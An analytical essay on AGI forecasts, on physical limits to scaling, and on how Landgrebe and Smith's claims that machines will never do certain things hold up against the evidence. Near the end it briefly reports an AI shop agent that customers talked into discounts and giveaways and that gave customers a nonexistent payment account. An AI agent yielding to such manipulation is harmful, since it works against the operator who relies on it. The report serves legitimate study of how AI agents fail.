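A more direct method is to extrapolate from the test scores themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which was above the trend and five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months.

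At 14 points a year, the record would reach 188 in November 2027. But no score on the scale marks AGI, and the index measures only what its tests cover. A forecaster who wants a date for AGI also has to judge which score would be enough.

Landgrebe and Smith accuse believers in AGI of extrapolating the past century's pace of innovation to an imagined future. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that technology will keep advancing because it always has. Airliners got faster for decades until about 1960, when they settled at around 900 kilometres an hour. Concorde showed that faster airliners were physically possible, but flying faster burned too much fuel and made too much noise.

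The criticism is weaker against scaling laws, which are based on measurements over many orders of magnitude and require no assumptions about the past century. But the improvement they predict can still stop for economic reasons long before it reaches a physical limit, as increases in airliner speed did. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 50 times as much computing power, so whether this kind of progress continues depends on physical supplies.

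### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency tracks 93 sites built for AI. Their capacity rose about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete.

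That growth rate can't last. Another tenfold rise by September 2028 would bring these sites to 170 gigawatts, and a further one by 2030 would bring them to 1,700, about half of the world's present average electricity consumption. The IEA expects far less. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the capacity of data centres of all kinds will grow from 120 gigawatts today to 240 by the end of the decade.

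A shortage of power lines can limit how quickly data centres expand. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, roughly as long as a large data centre, but transmission lines can take three to five times longer. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centre capacity than the grids can support, and the IEA says they won't build all of it. Some companies have installed jet engines on their sites to generate power, but those are in short supply too.

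Even one gigawatt allows a great deal of training. Nvidia's Rubin performs at most about 10^13 8-bit FLOP per joule. If half the site's power reaches the chips, and they run at a third of their top speed, 100 days of training comes to

10^9 × 10^13 × ½ × ⅓ × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run by mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations, nearly 30 times fewer. Electricity therefore limits how fast developers can scale up training, but leaves room for much larger runs than those of 2025.

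### Heat in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. In November 2025 Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. A common objection is that space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer there must radiate it.

A surface at temperature *T* radiates at most σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 460 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so each square metre of panel radiates about 920 watts, and radiating one gigawatt takes about 1.1 square kilometres. Real panels need somewhat more area because they are not perfect radiators and absorb some heat from the sun and the earth. Warmer panels can be smaller, and at 350 kelvin about 0.6 square kilometres would be enough.

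The solar panels would cover a larger area than the radiators. Sunlight near the earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that turn a quarter of it into electricity would have to cover nearly three square kilometres to produce a gigawatt. If the radiators weighed five kilograms per square metre, they alone would weigh about 5,400 tonnes and take 54 launches of 100 tonnes each. Such a station is physically possible, but the cost of launching and maintaining it is the limit.

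### Chips and memory

The IEA also reports shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory. It expects these shortages to last for years and has lowered its outlook for data-centre electricity use because of them. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 forecast on Astral Codex Ten, lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 as one reason AGI might come late. *mp's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, includes a forecast that computing power will grow by another factor of 100 to 400 by 2029–2031, before growth slows.

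The computer scientist Tim Dettmers makes the stronger claim that the chips themselves have almost stopped improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a post from December 2025, Dettmers (2026) argues that arithmetic gets cheaper as transistors shrink but memory doesn't keep up, so designers could easily put more arithmetic on a chip than its memory could supply with data. Dettmers thinks graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers could add only once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Dettmers expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Without the chip improvements that once paid for scaling, each further step would cost exponentially more, and Dettmers expected scaling to last only one or two more years.

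Dan Fu of Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI, replied a week later that developers were wasting most of their hardware's capacity. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed, and chips running models for users often use less than 10 per cent. The models of 2025 were also trained on older hardware, so they didn't yet show what the newest clusters could do.

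Fu's first point is correct but limited, because going from 20 to 100 per cent would be a one-off fivefold gain of the kind Dettmers describes. The second point has held up better. Test scores rose faster than their earlier trend in the following year, when Dettmers had suggested they might level off. Efficiency has also kept rising. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 performed about 4 × 10^11 16-bit FLOP per joule, and Rubin performs about 25 times as many with 8-bit numbers. The shorter numbers account for perhaps a factor of two.

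Dettmers has also predicted limits too early in the past. A LessWrong discussion, *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, quotes an older comment in which Dettmers said AI would reach its physical boundaries "within a couple of years", after perhaps another hundredfold gain. One reader was astonished that anyone would rule out a thousandfold gain over the next century. Still, Dettmers is right that the easy savings are finite. Ho and colleagues estimate that the current way of building chips may have a factor of about 200 left in energy efficiency, but Dettmers gives no law of nature that would prevent engineers from building chips another way.

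### Data

A training run of 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 220 trillion tokens, based on the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and the usual estimate that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, though they thought the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. A run with 50 times the compute would need about 1,500 trillion tokens, five times the central estimate. Training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on fresh text, but the benefit fades after that.

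A shortage of data was once among the strongest arguments against scaling. In *will scaling work*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum between an imaginary sceptic and believer, the sceptic argues that developers had 100,000 times less data than they needed and that no one-off trick would close such a gap. The believer proposes using synthetic data, which models produce themselves.

Developers have since made that work for tasks with answers that a program can check. A model attempts thousands of mathematical or programming problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The checking can sometimes be rough. Dettmers, who thinks AGI will not happen, and a small team at the Allen Institute for AI told a model that a piece of correct software contained a bug. The model invented a problem and improved the code, and its attempts became training data. The team kept an attempt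 if it overlapped enough with another attempt at the same change, without testing whether the code worked. The method could teach a smaller model to match or beat the larger one on a company's own code, with a few days of computing on a couple of chips.

Nobody has an equally easy way to produce data on calming a frightened child or negotiating with a supplier, where success may take months to show and people disagree about what it is. Collecting data from robots is similarly difficult because each attempt takes time and can break something. The shortage is therefore now one of particular kinds of data, which is harder to quantify than a general shortage.

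### Delay inside a training run

Adding chips can shorten training only so far, because some steps must wait for others. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the previous layer's output. Training then works back through the stack before it updates the parameters, and the next batch of text has to wait for the update.

Suppose a model has 120 layers, each layer needs four exchanges of data per update, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. One update then takes at least 4.8 milliseconds however many chips share the work, so 90 days allow about 1.6 billion updates. With four million tokens in each batch, training can use about 6.5 × 10^15 tokens. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the largest model that could be trained on enough text in that time has 3.2 × 10^14 parameters, and training it takes about 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

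In 2024 Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph of Epoch AI did this calculation in much more detail. They found that moving data starts to waste a large share of a three-month run's computing power above about 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP are infeasible. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year from their mid-2025 level, they will pass 10^28 FLOP in 2027 and 10^31 FLOP in 2031.

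The speed of light sets part of this delay, so engineers can't remove it completely. But the limit also depends on developers' choices. If they can double the batch without making each token less useful, the largest possible training run grows fourfold, because both the data and the model can double in size. They can also make models with fewer, wider layers or train for longer. The limit applies to one way of training one model, and a company can still run millions of copies of a finished model at the same time.

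### Forethought's estimates of the room left

In a 2025 note, Forethought estimates how much further AI could go if only physical limits mattered. It measures this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 2 with present methods, about 6 near Landauer's limit |
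| Chip production | about 5 with energy captured on earth, about 14 with all the sun's energy |

The software estimate starts from a person's lifetime of learning, which Forethought puts at 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumes that GPT-6 would need 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

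This is the least secure of the three figures. Under Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power, a lifetime of learning could take anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The figure for GPT-6 was a guess made before the model existed, and a gigawatt site would need about two years to do that much computation. The four to ten extra orders of magnitude are a judgement about how far the brain is from the best possible learner, a gap nobody has measured. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain before its lifetime of learning began.

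For chips, the higher figure is the gap between present hardware and Landauer's limit. Ordinary chips can't come close to that limit, so engineers would need a quite different kind of hardware to get near it.

The production estimate multiplies two possible increases. AI's share of the world's electricity, 0.1 to 0.3 per cent in early 2025, could rise about a hundredfold, and solar power on earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. The solar figure is extreme because, even if it refers only to electricity, panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about half the planet's surface, including the oceans. Capturing all the sun's output in space would provide the further nine orders of magnitude.

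Software alone would give 12 orders of magnitude, software and chips together 18, and all three 23 or 32. Forethought calls its note rough and leaves out regulation, cost and diminishing returns, so the totals are upper limits and don't predict when they would be reached. They also don't measure how capable a model would be. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, using a trillion times Chinchilla's computing power, or 12 orders of magnitude more, would lower its loss from 1.97 to 1.82, almost exactly the irreducible level. The loss would fall by only 0.15 even if the model became vastly more capable.

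How soon anyone could use this room depends on how fast industry can grow. Growing by five orders of magnitude takes about 17 doublings, which would take 33 years at one doubling every two years, or 15 months at one every four weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a study by Damon Binder in which an economy with abundant robot labour doubles its solar power within weeks. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone else has made such an estimate for a particular technology. Forecasters have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard it would be to build the things they expect from it.

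### How soon, and what would slow it

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

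Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They also extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out and the productivity gains that its staff report. The simple trends point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, points to February 2027.

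These methods agree partly because they rely on the same company, Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the number that changed the forecast most. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

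The group's dates have also moved in both directions within a year. At the end of 2025 it put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its leader Daniel Kokotajlo's date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the project reported only slightly shorter timelines. Swings this large suggest wide error bars, though good forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer, but puts fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

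Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is about automating AI research, while people who expect AGI late mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that is superhuman at everything else. That step may need data from other fields, which faster AI research doesn't supply. Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the acceleration depends on chips and electricity and can't far outpace their supply.

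The size of this effect depends on how much research time is spent waiting. If a quarter of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, infinitely fast researchers would make the project only four times faster. AI researchers could do better than this by choosing their experiments well, or by learning the same thing from smaller ones. Forecasters disagree about how much these methods would help, and existing data can't settle the question, because no laboratory has had far more researchers than its computing power could support.

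Erdil, who helped calculate the limits of both chips and training runs, expects such bottlenecks to matter a good deal. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, as one would expect if synthetic data is easy to produce mainly for checkable tasks.

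Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals take time to grow, which slows experiments. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where better theorists would still need a larger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, and no intelligence could predict them much further ahead than people can now. Laws and habits restrict what anyone may do. Physical laws set absolute bounds, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to erase a bit. Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing experiments in a dish that replace experiments on animals, but not the laws of physics.

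## How the impossibility claims have fared against AI systems

Forecasts based on scaling concern machines that nobody has built yet. Landgrebe and Smith have also claimed that machines will never do particular things, and some of these claims are specific enough to compare with existing systems.

| Year | What Landgrebe and Smith claimed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | No machine can master human dialogue in its full generality. |
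| 2021 | Nobody can engineer even the intelligence of an insect. |
| 2021 | Nobody can collect adequate training data for a car in the traffic of downtown San Francisco or on the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe. |
| 2022 | No machine can rival the cognitive performance of a crow. |
| 2024 | No machine can look after young children in a playground or answer a heckler with a witty riposte. |
| 2026 | No machine will cope with sequences of words, or parts of words, that are absent from its training data. |

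### Conversation

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines struggle to interpret even a single sentence, because doing so takes knowledge of the world. One of their examples was "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." A reader who knows that caught fish normally die will suspect that "them" means the people. Since 2012 computer scientists had collected such puzzles in a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. By the end of 2019 a language model got about 90 per cent of them right, and in 2023 Vid Kocijan and colleagues published a review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

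Holding a whole conversation is harder. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute tests with 284 people. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges took it for the human in 73 per cent of its tests. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 per cent. For ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected if the judges had been guessing.

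The games in Jones and Bergen's experiment were short, lasting five minutes and typically containing only eight messages. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit, and judges correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. In a comparison game that Alan Turing had also described, a man pretended to be a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that AI has passed the Turing test are premature. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences. They also found no significant link between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy, and they describe a 15-minute repeat of Jones and Bergen's experiment in which judges correctly identified the newer GPT-5 in only 41 per cent of games.

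A test in Finland used a newer model and set no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than other models had done in English, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. This preregistered prediction was wrong. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on slang and typing errors did worst, because the model used both convincingly. However, 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges would be right two-thirds of the time over a longer series.

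These experiments cover only part of what Landgrebe and Smith asked for. They said in 2019 that a machine would provide strong evidence of AGI if it could talk aloud for any length of time, see the other person's face and gestures, do more than answer questions, and never require its partner to make a special effort. The Finnish judges typed their questions, usually about five, and the machine only answered. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

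So the claim about dialogue in its full generality still stands, though the reasons given for it have held up less well. Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could ever collect enough data to train a machine to converse convincingly, and that machines would have trouble from the first sentence. But machines trained on recorded text now hold conversations in which many people can't tell them from a human.

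### Driving in open traffic

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith used the case of a self-driving car to argue that training data would never be adequate, because the car's surroundings keep producing variables that no training data contain. For example, a flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child ran after a ball, or a confused pedestrian might stumble out of dense fog.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, one of the two places cited in the impossibility claims. Its cars had driven about 53.5 million miles there by December 2025, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

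The best independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent.

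ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore counted only the 64 Waymo crashes that a human driver would probably have reported. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample there was small.

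Waymo's own figures cover many more miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers and 95 per cent fewer serious or fatal ones. It is too early to compare deaths alone, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance.

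The cars still avoid some of the hardest conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that it hardly ever snows where Waymo made its comparison, so the figures don't show how the cars would handle Lake Tahoe in winter. The figures also exclude motorways and don't adjust for the time of day. In May 2026 the company stopped using motorways in several cities until it could improve how its cars handled roadworks. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many cars stopped in the road because they sent more requests for help than Waymo's remote staff could answer.

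The power cut is a good example of what Landgrebe and Smith had in mind. It also shows that a machine can handle a situation badly without doing much harm, since a stopped car is a nuisance but rarely kills anyone. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly call a robotaxi narrow AI, but they were wrong that adequate training data for city traffic could not exist. The robotaxis' training data are adequate for driving in those cities, because the cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers do.

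### Insects, crows and household robots

Landgrebe and Smith judge insect intelligence by Rodney Brooks's standard of moving around, surviving and reproducing in a changing environment. Robots have made good progress with moving around. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich described a four-legged robot that climbed 120 metres up a Swiss hill without falling. It took 31 minutes, slightly less than the time signposts suggest for hikers. The robot had learned to walk in a computer simulation, and it combined data from its cameras and laser sensors with what it sensed through its feet, which helped when snow or tall grass hid the ground.

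Robots are less reliable at handling objects. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a robot in homes that were not in its training data. It could put dishes in a sink, make a bed and tidy clothes away, though it made mistakes. The company also varied the number of training homes, and with about 100, the robot did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as one trained in that home. This is evidence against the idea that a trained machine will fail in every new room.

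Longer chores are much harder. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, most of which took several minutes and involved more than one room. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for tasks it only partly finished. Small errors add up over a long chore. A robot that completes each step 98 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps in a row only about 36 per cent of the time.

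No robot finds its own energy outdoors and repairs its own injuries as an ant does, and none reproduces. By Brooks's standard, the claim about insects has held up, though an AGI would not need these abilities.

Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with a crow, in the University at Buffalo's announcement of their book, is harder to judge because they didn't name a test. One candidate is a 2002 experiment in which Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube in nine out of ten attempts. In 2016, however, researchers reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows also bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been using a skill typical of her species. If so, her behaviour would not clearly count as intelligent under the definition Landgrebe and Smith prefer. Although a language model can explain how to bend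 such a hook, no robot could live as a crow does for a week.

### Leaked answers and Goodhart's law

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith replied to people who cite rising test scores as evidence of general intelligence. They argued that the scores are misleading because test questions leak into training data, the tests contain errors, and companies optimise their models for the tests.

Their main example is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Leading models scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. But in February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could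 also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests they had seen the answers in training.

Leaked answers raise a model's score, while many of the flawed tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those its model had trouble with rather than a random sample. It found flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, which is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole set. If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent.

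Landgrebe and Smith point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit leaks, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out in September 2025. They acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, which explains part of the drop. They attribute the low score to the code not being public, but the 23 per cent came from the part of the test that uses public code. On private code from companies, the best model scored about 18 per cent. This smaller gap between public and private code is a better guide to the effect of leaks, though the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty.

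In December 2025, less than three months after the test's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 55.6 per cent on the public part. The company has since replaced that model several times. Companies may have begun to optimise for this test too, but the rise shows that 23 per cent was not a ceiling.

For tests of knowledge, Landgrebe and Smith cite Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. GPT-4 gave the exact wording 57 per cent of the time on one well-known test, which is hard to explain unless its training data included the questions. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting such leaks works reliably in every setting. When models grade other models, they tend to favour answers that are long or include citations, even if the content is no better.

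Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith's reference list gives an unrelated paper for this finding, which comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of 27 raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good, because some score higher by luck.

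These cases all illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, it holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, if a government judges schools by exam results, teachers start to teach to the exam, and the results become a worse guide to what pupils know. Landgrebe and Smith add that a fixed test can only sample a fixed distribution, so even a score achieved without gaming the test does not show how a model will behave when the world changes.

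This is a good reason to distrust scores on old public tests. It applies less to driving, because nobody can publish future traffic in advance. It applies a little to Jones and Bergen's Turing test, since they chose the shy young persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. The Finnish researchers avoided this by having the model write its own instructions.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't prove their thesis and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist leaks. They still predict that tests with fresh, secret and constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with what they haven't seen.

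### Problems that nobody had published

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. The model's final answer was correct in 49 cases, at an average cost of less than $3. Graders first marked several of these answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

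Leaked answers can't explain this result or proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Because the test had only 50 problems, the model's true success rate on similar ones could be as low as about 90 per cent. The problems were new but well defined, and physicists had used many of the same methods elsewhere, so the problems may not have been of a new kind. Landgrebe and Smith could say that the model combined familiar patterns, though physicists do that too.

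Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that machines fail on unfamiliar material. The study tested language models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed on larger ones. Critics noted that the models had to write out every move, and that the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. They also noticed that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution.

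The study showed that the models of that year lost track of long sequences even when the researchers gave them the method. But it is an odd example for Landgrebe and Smith to use, because the Tower of Hanoi has fixed rules and a fixed set of states, which makes it a logic system by their own classification. The non-ergodicity of the world therefore does not explain a machine's failure at it.

### Long and open-ended work

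METR measures AI systems by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. The model's success rate reached 80 per cent only on much shorter tasks, of around an hour. Newer models can do longer tasks, but someone who hands over a day's work still has to check the result.

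These tasks also have clear goals that a program can usually check, whereas running a shop does not. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous goods. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money. Later that year, a newer version with better tools made a profit in most weeks. But when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar vending machine in December 2025, they persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation.

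Customers who argue, lie and invent new tricks are the sort of changing environment that Landgrebe and Smith describe. An experienced shopkeeper would soon have stopped being fooled by their tricks. Claude's improvement between the two office trials suggests that the weakness is technical, though much of the improvement came from people redesigning the shop's procedures.

### Which results would count against them

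Landgrebe and Smith have set several standards that a machine could meet. According to Astral Codex Ten, their book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. If so, a machine that met all four of their 2019 conditions for conversation would refute them, even if it had no body beyond a camera and a microphone. A machine that coped with the human world about as well as people do, by any method, would also refute them. Their prediction about fresh and secret tests would fail if machines kept doing well on such tests for years and in many fields, not just physics and mathematics.

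Some of their other remarks would let them dismiss any such result. In 2024 they told one critic, Robert West, that it was a mistake to attribute intelligence to a computer because of its output. If output cannot be evidence of intelligence, a machine could pass every test of conversation and run a shop for a year without providing evidence against their claim. They also called ChatGPT narrow AI, although it can respond on almost any subject, because its training data are enormous but finite, but a person's experience is finite too.

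That position conflicts with their own definition of AGI, because we can only find out whether a machine copes by watching what it does. They could keep the definition and accept that machines have come closer to meeting it since 2019. Or they could say that real intelligence needs something besides coping, such as the will they think computers can never have, but then they would no longer be denying that engineers can build AGI as they define it.
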